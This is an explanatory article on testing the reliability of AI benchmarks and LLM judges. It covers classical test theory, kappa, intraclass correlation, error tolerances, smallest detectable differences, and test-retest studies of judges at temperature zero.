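# Testing the reliability of AI evaluators and benchmarks before trusting their scores

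## What it means for a scoring instrument to be reliable

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with the procedure for running a model on them and scoring the result. Developers use the scores to compare models, and companies consult them when deciding whether to release one. The evaluator that assigns the scores may be an answer key, a computer program, a person or, increasingly, another model. An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that grades other models' answers. The term also covers the model's instructions, scoring rubric and settings, because changing any of them can change the grades.

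People in educational testing, medicine and manufacturing check whether a scoring instrument gives the same result twice before they rely on it. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg, then 74, then 68 within a minute is useless for tracking a diet, even if its average is accurate. Reliability is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the measurement and changes only conditions that should not affect the result. Validity is how well the evidence supports treating the score as a measure of what its makers say it measures.

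Papers seldom report an AI judge's reliability alongside the benchmark results that depend on it. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that 46% of the 2025 text-generation papers they analysed used LLM judges, while only 16% of all the 2025 papers they analysed checked the judge against human raters. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 healthcare studies and found none that tested whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time.

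### The parts of a benchmark and where error enters

In one item from an imaginary medical benchmark, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin has a headache and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Under the rubric, an answer passes if it warns of bleeding and advises against ibuprofen. The model under test replies that ibuprofen can increase bleeding, so the patient should use it sparingly. An LLM judge receives the question, the rubric and the reply, and returns a verdict, which is its decision on that one item. In this case the verdict is fail. The benchmark has 200 such items, and the aggregate score is the percentage that pass.

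Error can enter at every step. The item's rubric does not settle whether "sparingly" counts as advising against the drug. Even with a clear rubric, a different set of 200 questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model might write "avoid ibuprofen" on the next attempt. The judge, also a language model, may fail the reply today and pass the identical reply tomorrow. The final calculation can also introduce error, for instance when the scoring program cannot parse the judge's text and counts it as a fail.

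Researchers can test the judge alone by storing the model's answers and having the judge grade the same text again. If they also rerun the model, they are testing the whole benchmark, and only part of the resulting variation comes from the judge.

### True score, random error and systematic error

Classical test theory, the long-established framework of educational measurement, starts from a single equation:

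observed score = true score + random error

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a "true score" as the average of the observed scores over replications of the measurement procedure. They reject reading it as the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure. A score therefore has no single true value until the investigator decides what counts as a replication. If a replication means running the same judge again on the same answers, the true score is that judge's long-run average. If each replication also brings in a new judge, the true score is an average over judges, and differences between judges become part of the error.

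Random error is the gap between one observed score and the true score. It varies unpredictably across replications and averages to zero. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when the measurement is repeated. Detecting systematic error requires a reference value from outside the instrument.

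Suppose experts carefully mark a model's answers and give it 70 points out of 100, while an LLM judge grades the same answers five times and gives it 75, 77, 76, 74 and 78. If the judge's long-run average is 76, its random errors are −1, +1, 0, −2 and +2, and its systematic error is +6 in every run. In classical test theory, the model's true score on this instrument is 76, even though the experts gave it 70. A hundred more runs would give a very precise estimate of the 76 but would not reduce the systematic error.

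Random error matters most when someone compares two models. If scores vary by two points when the test is repeated, a two-point lead may be due to chance. Benchmark papers rarely give readers enough information to tell. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites this figure but rightly cautions that differences reported without these checks need not all be noise.

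### Repeatability and reproducibility

How much a score varies depends on what the tester holds fixed, and metrology has a separate term for each case. Repeatability is the closeness of results under the same conditions, which JCGM lists as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeats made over a short period. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. Intermediate precision falls between the two. The procedure and location stay the same, but the repeats extend over a longer period and other things, such as calibrations or operators, may change.

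Medical researchers similarly distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. In a repeatability study, one clinician assesses the same patients more than once, while in a reproducibility study, different clinicians assess them (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*).

The terms apply to LLM judges with little change. A repeatability test has one judge grade the same stored answers several times in quick succession, with the same instructions and settings. Agreement between the runs can be low. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports three runs of each judge on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot conversations. It measures agreement between a judge's runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507.

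Swapping in a different judge tests reproducibility. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used three judges from different companies to grade the same 200 samples and reported their agreement on each metric. Agreement on noise sensitivity was low (alpha = 0.42), so a model's result on that metric depends a good deal on the choice of judge.

Intermediate precision has an awkward counterpart in AI because companies that host models sometimes update them without announcing it. A team that calls "the same" judge in March and again in September may be using two different instruments. Li and colleagues found no healthcare study that tested for this stability over time.

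### How a reliable instrument can still be wrong

A scoring program can be perfectly repeatable and still give wrong scores. Suppose a multiple-choice benchmark has 100 questions, its answer key is wrong on ten of them, and a short program compares each answer with the key. The program will return the same verdicts every time it scores the same answers. But a model that answers every question correctly will score 90, while a model that makes the same ten mistakes as the key will score 100. Repeated runs can't expose the errors because every run uses the same key.

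In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges, in part by showing each judge the same pair of answers in both orders. A judge that responds only to quality should favour the first position half the time. The researchers measured position bias as the distance from that even split, and test-retest reliability as the judge's agreement with itself over repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges they compared, 0.992, and also the worst position bias, 0.192. Its preference for a position was stable, which helped to raise its reliability score. The researchers had set the judges' temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, a common practice that makes verdicts more repeatable but no more correct.

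The same doubt applies to agreement between different judges. Li and colleagues point out that a judge from the same model family as the system it grades tends to have the same gaps in its medical knowledge, so neither recognizes certain errors. Two judges with the same gaps could therefore agree closely on a dangerous answer.

Papers in this literature use the word "reliability" differently. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) treats a judge as reliable only if it also agrees with independent human ratings, which in educational testing would be evidence of validity. This is a disagreement about labels, since both sides accept that stable scores are not enough on their own. They also accept that stable scores are necessary, because a judge whose verdicts change at random cannot track quality.

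### Cohen's kappa

Studies of pass/fail verdicts often report the percentage of items on which two raters agree. The figure flatters them, because two raters who handed out verdicts blindly would still agree on many items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The raters may be two people, a judge and a person, or one judge on two occasions.

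Suppose two raters grade 200 answers as follows.

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: pass | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Rater A: fail | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Suppose two raters agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%, and each marks 80% of the answers "pass". If their verdicts were independent, both would mark "pass" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the answers and "fail" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53, which means the raters' agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

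The same 85% agreement can yield a different kappa. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and agree on 17. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only about 0.52 and kappa is 0.69. Their verdicts are less lopsided than those in the table above, so less of the agreement is expected by chance. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) provides a clearer case, in which a person re-graded 521 citation fields that an LLM judge had sorted into three categories. The two agreed on 80.4% of the fields, less than in either 85% example, but with three categories kappa was 0.67.

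Most of the disagreement in the citation study was systematic. The judge and the person applied different rules to certain fields, such as whether a related but inexact publication type counts as a partial match. This pattern is visible in the table of verdicts but not in the single kappa value calculated from it.

Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when nearly every verdict is the same. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports that, in pilot testing of a hospital checklist, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item but a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of only 0.027. Almost all the ratings fell in one category, so chance agreement was also nearly 97%, and a few differing ratings were enough to leave observed agreement barely above chance. The same can happen on a benchmark where almost every answer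 passes, so its results should include both percentage agreement and kappa.

It also helps to know which version of kappa a paper used. Some versions assume that a rater guessing blindly would choose each category equally often. For the table of 200 answers, that assumption puts chance agreement at 0.50 and raises kappa from 0.53 to 0.70, even though the verdicts are the same.

### The intraclass correlation

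For numerical scores the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, where variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. In its simplest form:

intraclass correlation = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

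A benchmark's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. It is near 0 when almost all the variation comes from error and near 1 when almost none does.

The intraclass correlation depends on the models being tested as much as on the instrument. Suppose a benchmark's scores vary on repetition with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the error variance is 4. For a mixed group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100, the intraclass correlation is 100 / (100 + 4) = 0.96. For a group of leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same benchmark has an intraclass correlation of 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50.

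*Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that a study can raise its reliability coefficient either by reducing measurement error or by recruiting participants who differ more in age. The lower coefficient from a group of similar subjects still reflects a real limitation. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* explains that people use instruments to tell subjects apart, and the same amount of error makes this harder when the subjects are alike. A benchmark that easily separates strong models from weak ones may be unable to rank the best five. A coefficient from a mixed group is therefore poor evidence for a decision between close competitors, and a paper that reports one should state which models went into it. How high the coefficient needs to be depends on the decision.

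The intraclass correlation comes in several versions, and the choice matters when judges differ in severity. If one judge gives every model five points less than another does, both still rank the models in the same order. The "consistency" version ignores this offset, while the "absolute agreement" version treats it as error. An offset that all the judges share lowers neither version. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when their values differ, because a higher consistency figure is a sign of systematic differences between the measurements.

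Some biases even raise the coefficient. Lee and Harris observe that when bias varies from one test taker to another, it adds to true-score variance rather than error variance. Suppose the judge consistently favours a certain writing style, and this preference adds 4 to the true-score variance in the group of leading models, though it is unrelated to answer quality. The coefficient rises from 4 / 8 = 0.50 to 8 / 12 = 0.67. The benchmark now separates the models more reliably, but partly by their writing style.

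## Choosing the decision and the acceptable error before testing

A benchmark can be precise enough for one decision but not for another, so calling it "reliable" means little without naming the decision. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), requires evidence of precision for each intended use of a score. Under these standards, a general statement that a test is "reliable" is rarely enough.

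### Four uses of one benchmark

Suppose that on each of the 200 items in the imaginary medical benchmark, the LLM judge departs from its usual verdict one time in twenty.

A clinic might use this judge to screen individual replies before patients see them. Each verdict is then used on its own, so errors can't average out. Out of 200 replies, about ten will get a verdict that the judge would not usually give.

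In an aggregate score, many of those errors cancel. The number of passes varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1 items, or about 1.5 points out of 100. This is the standard error of measurement, the typical spread of an instrument's scores around their long-run average when the thing measured has not changed. Errors in one direction don't cancel. If the judge wrongly passes 3% of answers and makes no other mistakes, each answer has only a small chance of being misjudged, but the aggregate score is three points too high. Kane (2010) notes in *Errors of Measurement, Theory, and Public Policy* that, when people are measured, an error that is negligible for individuals can likewise have a substantial effect on estimates for a group.

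When someone compares two models, the error in each score adds to the uncertainty of the difference between them. Ranking ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten equally good models will produce about two spurious differences on average.

Rankings can also tolerate more error, because an offset shared by all the models, such as one from an unusually hard set of questions, does not change their order. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) distinguishes relative error, which excludes shared offsets, from absolute error, which includes them. In its example of a writing test, the relative standard error is 0.30 and the absolute standard error is 0.35.

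A release decision based on a pass mark depends on the absolute error in a model's score. If the mark is 80, a judge that gives every model two extra points will pass a model that deserved 79. Even without that bias, a standard error of 1.5 points gives a model with a true score of 79 about a one in four chance of reaching 80 on a single run. If its developer can run the benchmark four times and report the best result, the chance rises to about 69%. A model with a true score of 70 would almost never pass, even with four runs.

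### Consequences and reversibility

How much error is acceptable depends partly on what happens after a mistake. AERA, APA and NCME hold that decisions with greater consequences need more precision. They also ask for more precision when a decision is hard to reverse, such as rejecting an applicant to a professional school or concluding in a legal case that someone has a serious cognitive injury. Less precision may be enough if other information will corroborate the decision or if people can easily correct an early mistake.

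The same principle applies to AI. A company can withdraw a model it hosts after a bad release, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. A benchmark might therefore be good enough for a hosted release but not for a published one. Likewise, a judge that screens replies for a pharmacist to review can be noisier than one whose verdicts go straight to patients.

The principle does not supply a number. AERA, APA and NCME leave the minimum acceptable level to professional judgment.

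### Comparing error with the tolerance for error

Kane (1996), in *The Precision of Measurements*, offers a way to get from the decision to a number. The tolerance for error is how large errors can be before they interfere with the intended use. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Kane observes that a standard error of one ounce is needlessly precise for a bathroom scale and unacceptably large for a laboratory scale that weighs tissue samples. Kane's index divides one quantity by the other:

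error-tolerance ratio = typical size of the error / typical size of the tolerance

"Typical size" here means the root mean square, an average that gives large values extra weight. A small ratio means the instrument is precise enough for the job.

For a pass mark, the natural tolerance is the distance between the true score and the mark. Brennan's example uses blood-pressure readings that Llabre and colleagues took from 40 people in a laboratory, at home and at work. With a systolic cut-off of 120, one laboratory reading has an error-tolerance ratio of 0.41. One home reading has a ratio of 1.33, so its error is larger than the typical distance from the cut-off. Matching one laboratory reading requires averaging ten home readings.

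The same arithmetic works for a benchmark. Suppose the standard error is 1.5 points and the pass mark is 80. The ratio of the standard error to the distance from the pass mark is 0.15 for a model with a true score of 90 and 1.5 for a model with a true score of 79. The benchmark therefore works well for deciding whether the first model passes, but poorly for the second.

When the decision is which model to use, the acceptable error must be based on the practical effect of a one-point difference in score. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day that resemble the benchmark's items. Each percentage point on the benchmark then corresponds to ten failing replies a day. Before seeing any scores, the hospital can decide how many fewer failing replies would justify changing models.

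### The smallest detectable difference

Once the tolerance is expressed in points, the tester needs to know the smallest gap the benchmark can detect. *Standard Error of Measurement* (Harvill, 1991), a teaching module for educators, covers how to use the standard error to interpret single scores and score differences. The calculation for a difference has three steps.

1. Each of the two scores has a random error whose standard deviation is the standard error of measurement. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the difference is 2 × (standard error)².
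2. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of that, or √2 × the standard error.
3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero.

The smallest gap that measurement error alone would rarely produce is therefore:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

For two independent scores with the same standard error, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is about 2.77 times that standard error. If the standard error is 1.5 points, this is 1.96 × 1.414 × 1.5 = 4.2 points. A developer who reports a 3-point gain on this benchmark has not established that the model improved, because two runs of an unchanged model would differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. The gain may still be real, and 3 points is the best single estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about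 −1.2 to 7.2 points.

Missing a real decline is the more dangerous mistake in safety testing. If an update lowers a model's true safety score by 3 points, the observed drop will exceed the 4.2-point detection threshold only about 30% of the time. Even a true drop of 4.2 points would go undetected half the time, so "no detectable decline" on such a benchmark is weak evidence that nothing got worse.

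If the errors in repeated runs are independent, averaging two runs of each model lowers the smallest detectable difference from 4.2 points to 2.9, and averaging four lowers it to 2.1. For a single score against a fixed pass mark, the √2 drops out because the mark has no measurement error, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.9 points.

Someone who has only a published reliability coefficient can often recover the standard error from it:

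standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

For example, a coefficient of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 10.2 points give a standard error of about 2 points. Both figures must come from the same group of models. This standard error reflects only the sources of error that the original study allowed to vary, so a coefficient from repeated grading of stored answers doesn't measure how much the model's answers change.

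### Limits in other fields

COSMIN, an initiative that sets standards for choosing health measurement instruments, publishes the best-known reliability limits for health questionnaires. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures* (Prinsen, Mokkink and colleagues, 2018) rates reliability as sufficient if the intraclass correlation or weighted kappa is at least 0.70. Weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. The current version, *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024), keeps the 0.70 threshold and also applies it to unweighted kappa and ordinary correlations.

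COSMIN's separate criterion for measurement error requires the smallest detectable change to be below the minimal important change. The smallest detectable change is health researchers' name for the smallest detectable difference between one patient's scores at two different times. Prinsen and colleagues want researchers to determine the minimal important change by following patients over time and comparing their scores with an outside indicator of change, such as whether the patients report feeling better. If nobody has defined the minimal important change, the questionnaire's measurement error is rated "indeterminate".

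**Manufacturing.** In a gauge study, several operators measure the same parts repeatedly to find out how much of the variation comes from the measuring. A common rule of thumb accepts a gauge whose error takes up less than 10% and rejects one above 30%, with a grey area in between. It matters a great deal what the percentage is a percentage of. One version uses the tolerance, the range of sizes that the specification allows. SPC for Excel's *A Tale of Two Precision to Tolerance Ratios* gives the formula:

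precision-to-tolerance ratio = 6 × standard deviation of measurement error / (upper limit − lower limit)

In its example, the specification runs from 225 to 305, and measurement error accounts for 32.0 of a total variance of 562.9, or 5.7%. The measurement error's standard deviation is 24% of the total standard deviation, and the formula above gives 42% of the tolerance. The same gauge can therefore fall under 10%, between 10% and 30%, or over 30%, depending on the calculation.

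Some people in manufacturing reject the rule altogether. An article in Quality Digest, a trade magazine, argues that the precision-to-tolerance ratio overstates the damage from measurement error and that people use "artificial guidelines" to condemn usable instruments. It recommends tightening the specification instead to allow for the error.

**Drug laboratories.** *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), also known as M10, covers the measurement of drugs in biological samples. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical requirements for medicines. Laboratories check their method on calibration standards, which are samples they prepare with a known concentration. The measured concentration must fall within 15% of the known one, or within 20% at the lowest level the method can quantify. ICH training material adds that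 when a laboratory measures replicates, at least half of the standards at each concentration must meet the limit.

ICH's guideline Q2 covers a different group of methods, including those manufacturers use to test commercial drugs before release. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures* describes it as guidance on how to derive and evaluate the validation tests for each procedure. The companion guideline, ICH's *Analytical Procedure Development*, refers to "predefined criteria for performance characteristics", so the laboratory knows what counts as a failure before testing starts.

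### Whether these limits work for AI benchmarks

The numbers have a weaker basis than their wide use suggests. Mokkink and colleagues write that, in the absence of empirical evidence, they based their update mainly on discussions among themselves. An older set of criteria, reproduced in *Assessing medical professionalism*, required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, while COSMIN now accepts 0.70, and neither figure was derived from the consequences of choosing the wrong language model.

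Even a well-founded threshold for a reliability coefficient would transfer badly from one set of models to another, because the coefficient depends strongly on the spread of the models tested. A reliability of 0.70 allows the error to have a standard deviation about 65% as large as that of the true scores. In a mixed group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a benchmark could have a standard error of 6.5 points and still meet a threshold of 0.70. Its smallest detectable difference would be about 18 points, which is far too large for choosing between two leading models.

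A benchmark can also have too low a reliability coefficient and still be precise enough for the decision. If the true scores of a group of leading models have a standard deviation of 2 points, a standard error of 1.5 points gives a reliability of 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64, which is below COSMIN's limit. But if the only question is whether these models clear a pass mark 15 points below the weakest of them, an error of that size is unlikely to change the answer.

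COSMIN's rule about measurement error applies much better to benchmarks, since it compares error in points with a difference that matters. That difference is harder to find for a benchmark, because there are no patients to report whether they feel better. If a developer has never worked out how many points would change a decision, the benchmark's measurement error should also be rated "indeterminate".

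Laboratories apply these limits by comparing a measurement with a known concentration. The nearest equivalent for an LLM judge is a set of answers that experts have graded. "Within 15%" has no obvious meaning for a single pass or fail verdict, but it is still a good idea to set the criterion before testing, and doing so doesn't depend on using the laboratory's number.

A shared limit such as 0.70, even if arbitrary, prevents developers from choosing a generous tolerance for themselves. But testing against it answers the wrong question, as the 18-point example shows. A dated, written plan gives most of the same protection if it explains where the tolerance came from and outsiders can read it.

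### A test plan written in advance

The imaginary hospital uses model A and is considering model B. Its team fills in the following plan before running either model on the benchmark.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Replace model A with model B, or keep A. |
| Consequences of a mistake | Moderate. Staff can restore A within a day, and a pharmacist reviews replies about high-risk drugs. |
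| Deciding score | B's aggregate score minus A's on the same 200 items. |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 points, or about 50 failing replies a day. A smaller gain would not repay the cost of switching. |
| What counts as a repeat | The same questions, new answers from the model and new verdicts from the judge. The judge's version, instructions and settings stay fixed. |
| Error limit | A standard error of at most 1.8 points, which makes the smallest detectable difference just under 5. |
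| Reliability test | 30 complete runs of model A. The standard deviation of the 30 scores estimates the standard error. |
| If the error is too large | From 1.8 to 3.6 points, average four runs of each model. Above 3.6, do not use the benchmark for this decision. |
| Decision rule | Switch if B leads by at least 5 points and the pharmacists' check agrees. Otherwise keep A. |
| Check for favouritism | Two pharmacists grade a random sample of 100 questions answered by both models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. B must come out ahead here too. |
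| Changes to the plan | Allowed only before anyone sees B's scores, with a date and a reason. |

The team runs only model A in the reliability test so that nobody can adjust the limit after seeing how B performs. This assumes that B's scores vary about as much as A's, which the team should check if it averages several runs. The test uses thirty runs because a standard deviation from a few runs is a rough estimate. With ten runs, the true standard error could plausibly be 80% higher than the estimate, and with thirty it could be about a third higher. If the estimate is just under 1.8, averaging four runs anyway is safer.

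The decision rule favours the current model, A. If B is truly 5 points better, its measured lead will fall short of 5 about half the time, and the hospital will keep A. The team can accept this because it would only miss an improvement. If the team were testing whether an update had made the assistant less safe, missing a difference would be the more serious mistake. It would then need a lower error limit or a requirement to block the update unless the scores rule out a serious decline.

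## Repeating the same evaluation without changes

The simplest reliability test is to run the same evaluation again and count the verdicts that change. It should come first because its result is the baseline for later tests. If an AI judge changes 8% of its verdicts on identical input, a tester who rewords the judge's instructions and sees 9% change has learned almost nothing about the effect of the wording.

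### The test-retest procedure

The hospital team from the previous section could test its 200-item benchmark in six steps.

1. Fix everything that shapes a verdict: the judge's exact version, its instructions, the rubric, the temperature and other settings, and the parser, which is the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's text.
2. Switch off response caching.
3. Run the tested model once and store its answers.
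4. Have the judge grade the stored answers several times, each time in a fresh conversation.
5. Run the tested model again on the same questions, have the judge grade the new answers, and repeat.
6. Save every verdict with its item, run, date, the judge's full text and whether the parser could read it.

The hospital needs the figure from step 5 to choose between models. Comparing it with the result of step 4 shows how much of the variation comes from the model's answers. Suppose the aggregate score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points when the judge regrades stored answers and 1.8 points over complete reruns. The variances are 1.44 and 3.24. The difference, 1.80, comes from the model's answers and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

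Keeping the model version constant is difficult because companies often let customers request a model by an alias, a general name that the company can later point at a newer version. A dated snapshot is safer where one exists. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used aliases but checked that the version reported by the server stayed the same throughout. That check can miss some changes, because a company can change how it runs a model without changing the version name.

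A cache saves the reply to a request and returns it when the same request arrives again. Reruns served from a cache therefore match exactly, whether or not the judge is consistent. If the company offers no way to turn caching off, the tester can add a meaningless string to each prompt, but Ayyagari warns that this slightly changes the input.

Parser failures can look like changes of verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the parser could not read about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro because they hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Requiring the judge to fill in a form with a verdict field almost eliminated the problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their program recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round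 verdict, and they had not saved the judges' text, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Suppose the hospital's judge grades the 200 stored answers twice, and nine answers go from pass to fail while eight go from fail to pass. The aggregate score falls by only half a percentage point, so the team has to compare the individual verdicts to see that 17 have changed.

### Test-retest disagreement and flip rate

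Test-retest disagreement is the share of items whose verdict differs between two runs of an unchanged evaluation. In the hospital's case, 17 of 200 verdicts differed, or 8.5%. An item's flip rate is the share of its verdicts over many runs that differ from its most common verdict. Researchers use "flip rate" for both measures, though the two can differ widely.

Suppose a judge gives its usual pass/fail verdict on an item with probability p. Two runs disagree if the first gives the usual verdict and the second does not, or the other way round. So:

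flip rate = 1 − p

test-retest disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If p is 0.86, the flip rate is 0.14 and the test-retest disagreement is about 0.24. To calculate the disagreement from actual counts, the tester compares every pair of runs. If an item passes in eight runs out of ten, the flip rate is 20%. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 8 × 2 = 16 disagree, so the disagreement is about 36%.

The disagreement also gives the judge's contribution to the standard error of the aggregate score. The variance of a single pass/fail verdict is p × (1 − p), which is half the disagreement. If the judge's errors are independent across n items:

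standard error from the judge = √(test-retest disagreement / (2 × n))

For the hospital, the standard error is √(0.085 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points out of 100. A team that has kept the individual verdicts can therefore get a rough first estimate of the standard error from just two gradings of the same answers. With 200 items and an observed disagreement of 8.5%, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 5% to 12%.

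Finding out which items are unstable takes many more runs. If the judge gives its less common verdict on an item 10% of the time, five runs will all agree about 59% of the time, and ten runs about 35%. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for a published leaderboard. That is enough to describe the judge's overall behaviour, but it will miss many of the unstable items.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

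Setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical repeats, though many teams expect it to. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, which removes the deliberate randomness, but the scores can still differ slightly from run to run.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Companies that host models process many customers' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that batch size affects the order in which the chips add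 numbers. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes work associated with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that identifies varying server load as the main reason hosted models are not deterministic.

Most of these differences are too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the response builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that responses could change with the batch size and the number and version of the graphics chips. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict is exposed to the same problem.

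A team that runs a judge on its own machines can remove this source of variation, but the judge will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, this mode also makes output repeatable at temperatures above zero.

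Users of a hosted judge usually have no such control. *MÖVE* used GPT-4o mini at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and the scores still varied when it graded 200 samples ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These widths are small compared with the range between the best and worst models, but similar to the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

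Lowering the temperature still makes verdicts more repeatable. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. But a fully deterministic judge returns the same verdict on a near-tie every time, so rerunning it cannot show that the decision was close.

### Ten reruns of four judges at temperature zero

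Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, measured how much variation remains at temperature zero and how it affects rankings. The principal judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They graded stored answers from ten candidate models on three benchmarks, with ten reruns each. On Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions), the judge compares each candidate's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and picks a winner or declares a tie. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10.

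Ayyagari measures test-retest disagreement as a "flip rate", the share of pairs of runs that disagree. This rate differed about fortyfold between judges.

| Judge | Disagreement on Arena-Hard | Disagreement on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These averages combine many stable comparisons with a few very unstable ones. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. This disagreement rate was between 34% and 40% for all four judges.

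Ayyagari uses the comparisons whose results changed between runs as a proxy for close calls. Selecting only these comparisons explains part of their higher disagreement rate, because a single dissenting run out of ten makes 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 20%. The observed rate is about twice that because most of the unstable comparisons split more evenly. The rate on these comparisons was similar for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons were unstable.

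The overall ranking was much steadier than the verdicts. With Gemini as judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, and no candidate went from beating the baseline to losing to it. This is because, by the formula above, a disagreement of 4.94% over 500 questions adds a standard error of only about 0.7 points to a candidate's win rate (slightly less if some of the changes involve ties).

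An error of that size can still change the order of models with nearly equal scores. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini, as judge, reversed their expected order in four of the ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, even the top three on Arena-Hard differed from one run to the other in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Ayyagari also tested which neighbouring models in the ranking could be told apart if the benchmark had used a different sample of questions. He used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the existing ones and recalculates the scores. Each draw also used one of the ten judge runs for each question. If the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws, Ayyagari counted the two models as indistinguishable. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs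 on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2 were indistinguishable.

The counts were the same when Ayyagari removed the judge's variation and redrew only the questions. Separating these neighbours in the ranking would therefore take more questions, and rerunning the judge would not help. A test-retest study of the judge cannot by itself show that a ranking is precise.

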